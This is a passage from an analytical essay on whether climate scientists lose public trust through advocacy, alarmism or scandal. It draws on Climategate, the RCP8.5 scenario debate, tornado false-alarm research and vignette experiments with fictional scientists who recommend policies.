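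The Stanford totals could have stayed stable even if conservatives came to trust climate scientists less after 2009 and liberals came to trust them more, because the two changes could roughly cancel out in the average.

### Weather, recession and the Himalayan glaciers

Public concern about global warming had begun to fall before the hack. Gallup recorded a drop in the spring of 2009, and the Pew Research Center found another before December. The emails cannot have caused those drops, though they may have deepened the decline.

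Leiserowitz and colleagues considered the cold winter of 2009–10, when record snow fell in the south-eastern United States during their second survey. The snow may have affected some answers, but it cannot explain the earlier declines in belief, and November 2009 was the country's third warmest November on record. Krosnick preferred a longer-term weather explanation. Globally, 2008 had been the coldest year since 2000. He argued that people who trust scientists ignored this because scientists told them a single year means little, while people who distrust scientists judged by what they could see. In his data, the fall in belief from 84 to 74 percent since 2007 came from this distrustful minority. If he is right, existing distrust made people more likely to doubt the warming, and the emails were largely irrelevant.

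The recession is a good explanation for part of the change. Unemployment rose from 6.6 percent in October 2008 to about 10 percent, and psychologists have found that people who start to worry about one thing tend to worry less about others. This could explain why fewer Americans worried about the climate. It is harder to see why losing a job, or fearing that they might, would make people trust scientists less. Newspaper and television coverage of global warming had also fallen far below its 2007 peak, which could have made the subject seem less urgent.

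The remaining candidate was another scientific embarrassment, the IPCC's statement in its 2007 report that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was far too soon. The mistake became public in the weeks after the hack, and together with other errors it led the United Nations to order an independent review of how the IPCC checks its reports. The mistake probably had little influence on the survey by Leiserowitz and colleagues, because Hope dates the headlines about it to a few months after the emails.

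The glacier error is a useful comparison with the emails because it involved no leaked insults or refusal to share data. Hope reports that it produced a much smaller burst of searches. In Krosnick's June poll, only a quarter of people remembered hearing about mistakes in the IPCC report, fewer than remembered the emails. Yet 13 percent of all respondents said the mistakes showed that the scientists should not be trusted, compared with 9 percent for the emails. That is about half of those who had heard of the mistakes and little more than a quarter of those who had heard of the emails. Question wording may have contributed to the difference, and 81 percent of those who remembered the mistakes could recall no details. But among people who noticed, a published error that overstated a danger seems to have damaged trust at least as much as the private emails did.

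### Advocacy, secrecy or contempt?

The most quoted Climategate emails recommend no climate policy. They show scientists taking sides against McIntyre and other critics in a dispute about data. Critics of advocacy sometimes treat the episode as a warning about scientists who take sides, and it does give some support to the premise that credibility depends on seeming impartial. But a scientist can share data with opponents, or refuse to, whether or not he campaigns for a policy such as a carbon tax.

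Among Americans who followed the story, 69 percent agreed that scientists had changed their results to make global warming look worse, and 66 percent agreed that scientists had conspired to suppress research they disagreed with. The inquiries rejected both charges, apart from the misleading graph. Nobody asked Americans which part of the affair reduced their trust, so these beliefs are the nearest evidence. If these beliefs were the cause, people lost trust because they suspected dishonesty. This fits what Barnes and colleagues found about accusations of fraud and supports the reading of P2 in which impartiality matters as a sign of integrity.

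Secrecy probably made the suspicion easier to believe, and it also troubled people who accepted the science. The British journalist George Monbiot, who has long argued for action on climate change, called for Jones to resign soon after the emails appeared. By the following July he had changed his mind. In *Filth and Fury*, Monbiot (2010) still thought that Jones had at times "squelched" scientific openness and might have broken the law, but wrote that critics had "provoked [him] beyond endurance" and that Jones should stay, "but only just". Monbiot is one unusually attentive reader, but he objected to the secrecy rather than the alleged fraud, and of the two the inquiries confirmed only the secrecy.

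The scientists' contempt for their critics seems less important. If rudeness alone destroyed trust, liberals should have lost trust too, but only 9 percent of those who followed the story reported any loss. Liberals may have heard a gentler version from the news they chose, though, and people probably mind contempt more when it is aimed at their own group. An experimenter could separate these causes by showing some readers only the refusals to share data, others only the insults, and others only a scientist's call for a carbon tax.

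The affair is better evidence for spillover, the subject of P4. Only a handful of scientists wrote the damaging emails, but about half of the people who followed the story said they had less trust in climate scientists, most of whom had nothing to do with it. Years before Mann's defamation lawsuit, his employer investigated him over emails that Jones had written to him. Russell and colleagues blamed the university for not seeing that its secrecy put both its own reputation and that of British climate science at risk.

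This spillover affected perhaps only one American adult in eight, mostly people whose politics already inclined them to doubt the science, and overall trust was close to its old level within months. The spillover also came from conduct that the scientists had tried to keep private, while P4 concerns what happens when a scientist speaks out in public. The episode could give a colleague who wants to protect the field a reason to publish station lists and label graphs, but it gives him little reason to stay out of policy debates.

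## Are climate scientists alarmist, and what does a false alarm cost?

The IPCC seems to have lost some trust because its mistake about the Himalayan glaciers overstated a danger. Critics of climate science say such overstatement is typical and call it alarmism, meaning that a warning goes beyond what the evidence supports. In practice they use the word for a forecast that turns out too high, for a worst case presented as the likely one, and for a frightened tone. These can occur separately, since a scientist can sound frightened while giving an accurate forecast, or calmly make a badly wrong one, such as that the sea will rise five metres by 2050. None of them requires advocacy, so an exaggerated warning could reduce trust in scientists even if the public didn't mind their policy advice.

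### Schneider's double ethical bind

Critics who think the exaggeration is deliberate often quote Stephen Schneider, the climate scientist who later helped examine the accusations against Santer. In 1989 he told *Discover* magazine that scientists must tell the whole truth, including every caveat, but are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of a disaster, which requires public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, and make "little mention of any doubts". He said no formula could solve this "double ethical bind", and each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest. He added, "I hope that means being both."

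Schneider's critics usually leave out that last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon also attributed to him a sentence he never said, "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Schneider replied in *APS News*, a physicists' newsletter, that he had been complaining about sound bites, which leave no time for the caveats or for all the plausible threats. Times Higher Education's *No grey areas in a green's world* reports his claim that the lines about scary scenarios were a tongue-in-cheek caricature of dealing with the media.

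The full quotation mostly supports Schneider, since he describes a pressure and ends by hoping that scientists will resist it. But it doesn't fully clear him, because speaking of a balance between being effective and being honest implies that a scientist can't always be both.

He suggested that scientists use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. Saying that greenhouse gases load the dice, for example, conveys that hot summers are becoming more likely without predicting one next year. He also suggested that scientists publish at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who wanted the caveats could find them. He admitted that the longer works would rarely get enough attention, which means that most people would have to learn about the uncertainty from the metaphors. Finally, he urged scientists to tell audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds"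 are scientific questions, while "what to do" is a choice about values.

### Old forecasts and later temperatures

If climate scientists had habitually exaggerated, their old forecasts should have been too warm. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with measured temperatures up to 2017. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four were too warm and three were too cool. Schneider co-wrote one of the projections that were too warm and one that was too cool.

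A projection can miss because the model gets the physics wrong or because its authors guessed future emissions wrongly. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues used forcing, the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other pollutants, in watts per square metre. They divided each model's warming by its forcing and multiplied by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

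Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from 1.5 units of forcing, but the world warmed by 0.6°C from 1.0 unit. The forecast was 50 percent too high, but the model's physics was right because warming per unit of forcing was the same in both cases, with an implied response of 2.2°C. By this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Two of the others were too sensitive to forcing, and one was not sensitive enough.

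James Hansen's 1988 projections show why the distinction matters. He published three scenarios and called the middle one "perhaps the most plausible". It projected too much warming, but it passes the second test because most of the error was in the forcing. That is a good defence of his model, but it is less use to someone who heard the forecast in 1988 and planned for that much warming.

Two of the researchers, Zeke Hausfather and Gavin Schmidt, often defend climate science in public, though anyone can repeat their comparison. More seriously, the comparison covers only temperature, while many alarming claims concern floods, harvests or deaths. Some newer models have also projected too much warming, so in 2022 Hausfather, Schmidt and others warned fellow researchers in *Nature* against simply averaging the latest models. The IPCC had already adjusted its 2021 projections for the same reason.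 Still, the record up to 2017 gives little support to the charge that forecasts of warming were systematically too high.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that climate scientists are usually biased towards caution. They reviewed earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with what happened. In 2001 the panel projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than the models had simulated. IPCC projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

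Roger Pielke, a critic of the panel, made one of the comparisons. He found that the sea had risen faster than two of three early reports had forecast. The first report, in 1990, had projected too much warming, but the next three together were in line with observations.

Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists value restraint and therefore demand stronger evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one. They call this "erring on the side of least drama". It is a case of inductive risk in which scientists, perhaps without noticing, treat a false alarm as worse than a missed danger. Brysse and colleagues also think that scientists who saw the attacks on Schneider, Santer and Mann may have played down threats for fear of the same treatment.

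The low sea-level projections are better established than this explanation for them. Ice sheets are hard to model, and scientists who left out a process they could not calculate may not have been trying to avoid drama. The review also drew on a handful of studies with overlapping data. One of its examples was that carbon dioxide emissions were then tracking the highest scenarios, but Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* reports that emissions in recent years have largely followed a middle path.

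Climate scientists' projections have been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s, the Harvard researcher Alexis Berg argued in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*. Berg was objecting to a *New York Times* article that claimed scientists had got climate change badly wrong by underestimating it.

### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

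The charge of alarmism is much stronger when it concerns worst cases. To project temperatures, modellers have to assume future emissions. In 2007 the IPCC wanted a few scenarios that spanned the published range, and RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) says researchers aimed to cover 99 percent of it. The highest of these was RCP8.5, named after its forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. It has coal use roughly quintupling by then. According to The Week's *The worst-case climate scenario just got better*, carbon dioxide almost triples to 1,135 parts per million, and the world warms to about 4.5°C above its pre-industrial temperature.

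RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy, and many people called it "business as usual", a phrase with two meanings. In 2021 the climate scientist Chris Field and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, defended the label as "100% accurate" for a world without climate policies. But *Should the RCP 8.5 Emissions Scenario Represent "Business as Usual"?* (2021), a brief from the Canadian climate research centre PCIC, takes the phrase to mean *current* policies without much further effort. RCP8.5 is one possible, though extreme, projection of emissions without climate policies, but a poor projection of emissions under current policies, which is probably what a newspaper reader has in mind.

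Hausfather and the climate researcher Glen Peters made this objection in *Nature* in 2020, calling the "business as usual" story misleading. In *BAU wow wow* (2020), Schmidt replied that he would happily drop the term but didn't find the change very substantive. The science would stay the same, but whether 4.5°C sounds to the public like a remote danger or the expected result depends largely on the label.

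Other scientists defended the scenario itself. Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy argued in 2020 that total carbon dioxide emissions, past and expected, matched RCP8.5 better than its companion pathways up to 2050. Hausfather and Peters replied in *RCP8.5 is a problematic scenario for near-term emissions* (2020) that lower pathways fitted fossil fuel emissions better and that the match depended on unusual assumptions about emissions from land. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy answered in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* that the atmosphere responds to total emissions, whatever their source. That is true, but a match up to 2050 cannot justify the label for 2100, when RCP8.5 is at its most extreme.

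In April 2026 the scientists who design scenarios for the next IPCC report dropped the highest-emissions scenario in the old range, SSP5-8.5, the direct successor of RCP8.5. Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, wrote that such high emissions "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model.

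| Scenario | CO2 emitted, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Median warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old highest) | about 7,600 | 4.7°C |
| High (countries roll back climate policy) | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
| Medium (2025 policies continue) | 2,814 | 2.9°C |
| Very low (new lowest) | 310 | 1.6°C |

Some of the fall in projected warming is real progress. In the Skeptical Science commentary *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Piers Forster estimate that a world without climate policy would have been heading for about 3.5°C, the average of the published no-policy scenarios. Current policies and technology lead to about 2.8°C, so progress accounts for about 0.7°C of the fall. The other 1°C, between 3.5°C and RCP8.5, was never likely. Anyone who presented RCP8.5 as the expected result of doing nothing therefore overstated the warming by about a degree.

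Pielke (2026) goes further in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, arguing that the scenario was flawed before renewables became cheap, that it describes an impossible future, and that tens of thousands of papers therefore rest on "a foundation of sand". He is right that the problem is older than cheap solar power. But Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility a subjective judgement, and implausible doesn't mean impossible. The problem also affects some papers more than others. A study of what 4°C of warming does to wheat can still be sound, while one that uses RCP8.5 to predict the 2090 harvest probably isn't.

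RealClimate says that replacing the scenarios was routine, because modellers need new ones for every round of simulations. That addresses the accusation that the change was a sudden confession, but not the complaint about the label. The old scenarios also erred on the low side. Van Vuuren and colleagues found that many of the low-emission paths no longer fitted recent trends, and some overshoot of 1.5°C now seems unavoidable.

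Opponents of climate policy quickly used the change. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) reports that on 16 May President Trump announced that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC had admitted no such thing, and it does not develop the scenarios. A year earlier, a White House order had listed RCP8.5 among examples of misleading science. The attackers were trying to spread distrust from one scenario to a whole field, which is the spillover in P4. We can't tell from these attacks how many people changed their minds, and Trump had dismissed climate science long before.

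The argument over labels has already moved to the new scenarios. In September, Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells described them in the *New York Times* as alarming new "forecasts". Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, objected that they are not forecasts. He is right on this narrow point, because Van Vuuren and colleagues assign no probabilities to them. The danger is still serious. WCRP warns in its *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* that warming under the new high scenario could exceed 4°C by 2100.

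### Fear, hope and credibility

A scientist can describe a likely outcome accurately and still sound terrified. *Narratives of hope and concern* (van Eck and van der Meer, 2025) tested whether this makes scientists less credible. In the study, 882 Americans read a blog post by a fictional climate scientist who was either confident that people could limit the danger, "extremely scared", or unemotional. Half the readers of each version got facts about heat waves, and the other half got a story about a heat wave that closed his children's school.

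On a scale from 1 to 7, the frightened professor scored 5.01 for credibility, the hopeful one 5.02 and the neutral one 4.86. These differences could easily be due to chance. The averages and group sizes imply a 95 percent range for the effect of fear, compared with the neutral version, from a loss of about 0.05 points to a gain of about 0.35, so a serious loss is unlikely. Emotion did matter in one combination. When Wilson told the personal story, the hopeful version scored 5.18 and the neutral one 4.70, perhaps because describing your children's suffering without any feeling seems odd.

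Readers found the post that expressed fear more emotionally intense, but they didn't see climate change as a greater risk or become more willing to act. The experiment tested only one short post, and the fearful version added no exaggerated facts. It also measured trust only in Wilson, so it can't rule out an effect on trust in other climate scientists.

Earlier researchers instead studied whether people believe dire messages. Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, gave 97 students an article about global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Among students who strongly believed that the world is just, the dire ending increased doubt about global warming. Feinberg and Willer reasoned that the prospect of innocent children suffering threatened this belief, so the students rejected the warning. A second, even smaller experiment supported them.

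Later results are mixed. Van Eck and van der Meer cite an experiment in which pessimistic messages increased concern and willingness to act, although they found no such increase in their own experiment. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 approaches on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. A gloomy text increased sharing of climate information the most, but none of the approaches got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for tree planting. A dire tone may therefore fail to persuade some people, but there is little evidence that it makes scientists less credible.

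### Tornado warnings that come to nothing

When an exaggerated forecast doesn't come true, people may ignore the next warning. Tornado warnings are a good test of this "cry wolf" effect because forecasters issue many of them and people soon learn whether a tornado came. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After controlling for tornado strength and other factors, they found more casualties where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent.

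Surveys of what people do are less consistent. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or otherwise protect themselves. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such relationship in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. In both studies, people's impressions of how often warnings were false had little relation to the true rate in their county. This makes the effect harder to explain, because people can hardly lose patience with false alarms they haven't noticed. Perhaps counties with many false alarms differ in some other way that makes tornadoes deadlier.

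The cry-wolf effect is therefore probably real but modest, and certainly far weaker than in the fable, where the villagers stop coming altogether. Ripberger and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people trusted the weather service less if they thought it often warned them needlessly, and also if they thought it often failed to warn them.

Forecasters cannot reduce both false alarms and missed tornadoes at once unless their forecasts improve. Suppose 100 threatening storms produce ten tornadoes, each tornado kills ten people if nobody shelters, and everyone who shelters survives. A cautious forecaster warns only about the most dangerous storms, while a sensitive one warns about many more. 80 percent of people obey a warning from either forecaster.

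| | Cautious | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 12 | 36 |
| Tornadoes with a warning | 6 | 9 |
| Missed tornadoes | 4 | 1 |
| False alarms | 6 (50%) | 27 (75%) |
| Deaths | 52 | 28 |

Under the cautious forecaster, 52 people die, 40 in tornadoes the forecaster missed and 12 after ignoring a warning. The sensitive forecaster saves 24 more lives but raises 21 more false alarms. If those false alarms make people less likely to take shelter, the sensitive forecaster still does better unless the share who take shelter falls from 80 percent to below about 53 percent, a loss of about a third. Even increasing the death toll under the sensitive forecaster by 29 percent, the top of Simmons and Sutter's range, gives only about 36. Warning more often does better in this invented example because taking shelter causes little disruption and tornadoes are deadly. If every false alarm closed a city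 for a week, the cautious forecaster might be right.

### From tornadoes to the climate

People can learn how often tornado warnings are false because they receive so many. Global warming happens once and takes decades, so nobody can build up a similar record of responding to warnings about it and seeing them prove false. This could weaken the cry-wolf effect for climate change. It could also make the effect less fair, since people without such a record may judge climate warnings by other failed predictions of doom, including those of people who were never climate scientists. Politics also influences whether people think a climate warning has failed, as it influenced their reactions to the stolen emails.

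A false climate alarm would cost far more than a false tornado warning, which sends people to a basement for twenty minutes, because governments would have rebuilt power stations and raised fuel prices for a danger that never came. People might forgive it less easily. But scientists would have more time to correct themselves, because a tornado warning is mostly right or wrong within the hour, while a climate projection can be revised long before the year it describes, as RCP8.5 was.

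A climate warning can also prevent what it predicts. Sheltering from a tornado doesn't stop the tornado, so everyone can see afterwards whether the forecaster was right. If countries cut emissions because scientists warned them, the worst case doesn't happen, and the warning looks false to anyone who forgets the cuts. Scientists can guard against this by stating the conditions when they give the warning, including how much coal the world would have to burn for it to come true.

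## Experiments on scientists who recommend policies

A scientist can lose trust over a bad forecast or a misleading graph without recommending any policy. Vignette experiments with invented scientists can show whether a recommendation reduces trust by itself. These experiments mainly test P2 and P3, which together imply that a scientist who recommends a policy will seem less impartial and therefore less credible. One of them also tests P4, the premise that the loss of credibility spreads to other scientists.

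### Six Facebook posts

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University published the best-known of these experiments in 2017. Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, describes how they recruited a nationally representative sample of 1,235 Americans and showed them a short biography of a fictional Dr. Dave Wilson. Some read that he was a climate scientist, others that he was the chief meteorologist at a local television station. Each person then read one of six Facebook posts by Wilson:

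1. a recent finding, that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million
2. the risks and impacts of climate change
3. the pros and cons of two policies for limiting it
4. a call for action that named no particular action
5. a call to limit carbon dioxide from coal-burning power plants
6. a call to build more nuclear power plants

Afterwards people rated Wilson's credibility and motives, and said how much they trusted climate scientists or weathercasters in general. Only the nuclear post lowered his credibility, making him seem both less competent and less trustworthy. Eos, a magazine for earth scientists, describes the loss as slight.

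The publisher's press release, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists than previously thought* (2017), counts five of the six statements as harmless. This makes the evidence sound stronger than it is, because three of those five recommended nothing. Of the three statements that urged action, one damaged the scientist's credibility. The press release also suggests that people object when a scientist endorses a specific policy, but limiting emissions from coal plants is a specific policy too, and endorsing it did no detectable harm.

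Kotcher and colleagues offered several explanations for the nuclear result. Just over half of Americans polled in 2014 opposed building new nuclear plants. Readers may also have suspected that Wilson was using climate change as an excuse to expand nuclear power. IFLScience quotes a third possibility from their paper: some people wrongly believe nuclear power is a major cause of climate change, and to them Wilson would have seemed not to know his subject. A scientist could correct that misunderstanding in a sentence, but a suspicion about motives would be much harder to dispel. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

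Most of the posts had no significant effect on trust in climate scientists generally, which is weak evidence against P4. Readers had first read about Wilson only a minute earlier, so they had little reason to change their opinion of a whole field because of him. The Climategate emails did lower some people's trust in other climate scientists, but they came from real, prominent researchers and got weeks of news coverage.

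### Four hazards and eight proposals

If recommending nuclear power hurt Wilson's credibility because it was controversial, other controversial proposals should hurt it too. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers, Kotcher and colleagues, 2017) tested this in the autumn of 2015 on 2,453 American adults who matched the population in gender, age and education. Each participant read an extract from a newspaper article by Dr. Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the dangers, while the others also proposed new legislation that was either mild or controversial.

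Readers rated Wilson on nine qualities, such as honesty and intelligence, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score from 1 to 8. The table shows how each proposal changed the score compared with the version that only described the dangers. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Topic | Mild proposal | Change | Controversial proposal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | Signs about hand washing | +0.22 | Compulsory yearly flu shots | −0.38* |
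| Marijuana | Warning labels | −0.05 | Limits on medical marijuana | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | Weather alerts | +0.28* | Limits on coastal building | +0.26* |
| Climate change | Tax rebates for solar panels | +0.29* | A more contested climate measure | +0.01 |

These effects are small. The standard deviation was 1.42, so recommending compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's rating by about 0.27 standard deviations, and recommending the solar rebates raised it by about 0.2.

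Controversy only partly explains the results. In a pre-test with 202 other people, the contested climate measure scored 3.82 out of 5 for controversy and compulsory flu shots scored 4.10, yet only recommending the flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility. Beall and colleagues concluded that the topic and the particular proposal mattered more than how controversial it seemed. They suggested that people objected to the flu shots because the law would have applied to everyone's body, whereas few people own property on the coast. This explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results.

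With only about 200 readers in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of a quarter of a point. The contested climate measure might therefore have had a modest effect that the study missed, and the gap between a significant 0.26 and a non-significant 0.22 is too small to mean much. A programming error in the questionnaire also gave each rating eight buttons, with the labels 1 to 7 printed in the spaces between them. The error probably made the ratings less precise, but it can't easily explain differences between groups, because every group saw it.

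### How perceived motives carried the effect

Beall and colleagues also asked readers why they thought Wilson had written the article. Readers rated six possible motives from 1 to 7. The researchers then estimated how much of a proposal's effect on credibility passed through each motive. They multiplied the proposal's effect on the motive's rating by the difference in credibility associated with one extra point on that rating.

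When Wilson recommended compulsory flu shots, readers' belief that he wanted to serve the public fell by 0.37 points. Each point of that belief was associated with 0.41 points of credibility, so this motive accounts for a loss of about 0.15 points (0.37 × 0.41). Readers' belief that he wanted to give impartial information fell further, by 0.68 points, but each point was associated with only 0.09 points of credibility, so this accounts for a loss of just 0.06. He gained 0.06 from seeming keener to persuade people to act, which readers apparently liked. All six motives together explain 0.21 of the 0.38 points of credibility he lost.

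This fits poorly with P2. Readers noticed that a scientist who wanted compulsory flu shots was less impartial, but they cared far more about whether he meant well. Once the researchers controlled for the other motives, believing that Wilson was acting on his political views had no detectable connection with his credibility on any of the four topics.

The calculation assumes that perceived motives influence credibility and not the reverse. Beall and colleagues assigned the articles at random, but they couldn't assign readers' views of Wilson's motives, and people who already find someone credible tend to think he means well.

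They describe an earlier experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney that avoids part of this problem by changing people's expectations directly. People who had learned that most climate scientists aim to inform trusted a purely informative message more and a persuasive one less. The pattern was reversed among people who had learned that climate scientists aim to persuade. The first result fits Pielke's warning about stealth advocacy, because an audience that expects information may feel deceived when it gets advocacy. But the second result means that a scientist who sticks to the facts can also lose trust if the audience expects persuasion.

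### Scientists who state their values

Pielke and Schmidt advise scientists to be open about the values behind their views. In *Values in environmental research*, Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) tested whether audiences reward such openness. They ran two online experiments in September 2015, with 494 and 482 American adults, who were on average younger, better educated and more liberal than the general population. All participants saw the final slide of a talk by a fictional Dr. Riley Spence about bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in plastics, whose health risks scientists disagree about.

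In the first experiment, Spence concluded either that BPA harms people or that it doesn't. In the second, he recommended either stronger or weaker regulation. On some of the slides, he also stated his values, giving priority either to economic growth or to public health. The table shows the resulting changes in trust, measured on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What Spence's slide said | Finding | Recommendation |
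|---|---|---|
| Economic growth is a priority (compared with no stated values) | −0.89 | −1.05 |
| Public health is a priority (compared with no stated values) | −0.46 | −0.27 (not significant) |
| BPA is harmful, or needs stronger regulation (compared with the opposite) | +1.33 | +1.46 |

Stating values never increased trust significantly, even among readers who shared them. In the first experiment, readers who put public health first trusted Spence 0.92 points less if he announced the same priority and then reported that BPA was harmful. When he recommended stronger regulation instead, announcing that priority made almost no difference to their trust. Perhaps people expect a recommendation to rest on values but suspect a finding that matches the scientist's values. Elliott and colleagues caution that such comparisons involve small groups, the smallest with 67 people divided among three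 versions of the slide.

Two other researchers repeated the first experiment in October 2021 with 988 Americans and published the results in 2022. When they analysed both sets of data in the same way, a scientist who disclosed any values scored 0.52 points lower in the old data and 0.12 points lower in the new. The 95 percent range for the new result ran from a loss of 0.28 to a gain of 0.04, so the difference may be zero. They also did not find that readers preferred a scientist who shared their values. Readers rated a scientist who put public health first about 0.65 points above one who put growth first, and this seemed to hold whichever priority the readers had themselves.

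The replication deserves more weight because its sample was twice as large, though liberals outnumbered conservatives in it by more than two to one. The researchers suggest that the pandemic might have accustomed people to hearing scientists talk about protecting public health. The replication also used a different rating scale. Neither study supports the idea that disclosure increases trust, but the replication makes a large penalty look unlikely, at least on a subject as obscure as BPA. Pielke's case for openness doesn't depend on whether it increases trust.

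In both studies, the scientist's finding had a much larger effect than disclosure did. In the replication, the scientist who reported that BPA causes harm scored 5.47 out of 7, about a point higher than the one who reported that it doesn't, who scored 4.48. People may think that a scientist who reassures them about a chemical is working for its manufacturer, or that it is safer to believe a warning.

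### Less neutral but still credible

Support for policy advocacy was 49 percent in the 68-country survey, but it seems higher when people think of climate scientists. Cologna, Knutti and colleagues (2021), in *Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy*, found majority support in all three groups. Van Sebille and colleagues put public support at 74 percent in the United States and 70 percent in Germany. They also cite a survey by Fabian Dablander and colleagues in which only 29 percent of scientists said they engaged in advocacy, though 58 percent were willing to.

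In the 2021 study, people thought a hypothetical scientist was less objective when he advocated a policy, but no less honest or trustworthy. They also thought he was more inclined to act in society's interest. P3 was therefore right about his image, but P2 was wrong that his credibility would fall with it.

In January 2025 van Sebille and colleagues found much the same in the Netherlands, after analysing the answers of 996 people in an experiment that used an article about replacing garden tiles with plants. One version of the article gave facts in a neutral tone. In the other, the same fictional professor also told readers to get rid of their tiles and said that he had removed his own. Readers of the second version were more likely to say that the article mostly gave the author's opinion, yet they rated him as slightly more credible. Both versions averaged a little above 5 out of 7, and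 the published statistics imply a gap of about 0.16 points, or 0.18 standard deviations. His ratings rose most on sensitivity and did not fall significantly on any of the nine qualities.

Few people object to plants, so the experiment is weak evidence about advocacy for an unpopular policy. The second version also added a personal story and an admission of uncertainty, either of which might have raised the professor's credibility. He may also have gained credibility from following his own advice, since Van Sebille and colleagues point to earlier research in which a scientist's credibility fell sharply when people heard that he had a large carbon footprint. Both versions had a headline saying that removing all tiles from Dutch gardens is good for the climate, so the professor did not sound fully neutral even in the neutral version.

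### The proposal matters more than the act of proposing

The experiments by Kotcher, Beall, van Sebille and their colleagues compared 12 recommendations with purely informative statements. Two recommendations lowered the scientist's credibility, four raised it and six had no detectable effect, which suggests that the act of recommending is not itself the problem. The two that lowered credibility were for nuclear plants and compulsory flu shots, which many people fear or resent.

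Scientists can also lose trust by reporting facts without recommending a policy. Nisbet, Cooper and Garrett, whom Beall and colleagues cite, found that liberals and conservatives both trusted scientists less after reading science that challenged their beliefs. Scientists who avoid recommending policies in order to stay credible would therefore also have to avoid reporting unwelcome findings.

The results are less comforting for a scientist who believes that only an unpopular policy will work. Signs about hand washing hardly need an eminent doctor's support, because few people oppose them. An expert's support could matter much more for compulsory vaccination, but it is also more likely to reduce trust in the expert. Experiments on unpopular but important policies would be the most informative for P5, which compares this loss of trust with what the advocacy achieves, but there have been very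 few.

### Limits of the experiments

Dr. Wilson, Dr. Spence and the Dutch professor had no public record for readers to judge. People may forgive a real advocate's unpopular proposal because of his record, or dismiss a sensible one because he is known as a partisan. Readers also met each scientist in the experiments only once. Someone who sees the same climate scientist demand a carbon tax every week for ten years might come to regard him as a campaigner, or might get used to it. Van Sebille and colleagues think repeated advocacy could even increase credibility, but they did not follow their readers over time.

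No one challenged the invented scientists in these experiments. In a real dispute, opponents can use a scientist's recommendation as evidence that the research is biased, and the experiment by Barnes and colleagues suggests that an accusation of bias can lower belief in the findings. Even if advocacy does no harm by itself, it might make such an accusation more convincing. Researchers could test this by showing half the readers of each version an accusation of bias against the scientist. The existing experiments also cover mostly written statements, though other researchers have tested protest and party endorsements, which might provoke stronger reactions.

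Credibility ratings also don't directly measure influence, which is what P1 is about. A reader can call a scientist honest and competent and still reject the finding or vote against the policy. When Eos asked the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky about Kotcher's results, he said that whether a credible scientist's statement changes anyone's mind was a different question. The Dutch results suggest he was right to separate the two. Readers found the professor who urged people to remove their tiles more credible, but they were generally no more likely to feel called to green their own gardens.

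Opposite reactions can also cancel out in an average. If a recommendation raises credibility by half a point among two thirds of an audience and lowers it by a full point among the rest, the average doesn't change. Something like this happened on a small scale in the Netherlands, where advocacy helped the professor among readers who worried about climate change and hurt him among those who didn't. Beall and colleagues found little sign of a similar split between liberals and conservatives, but with about 200 people in each group, their study would probably have detected only a large one.

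## Climate scientists who protest and break the law

The fictional scientists in those experiments only wrote articles and posts. Some real climate scientists march, block roads and wait for the police to arrest them. People who accept a policy recommendation from a scientist may still object to scientists blocking roads.

### From Hansen's arrests to Scientist Rebellion

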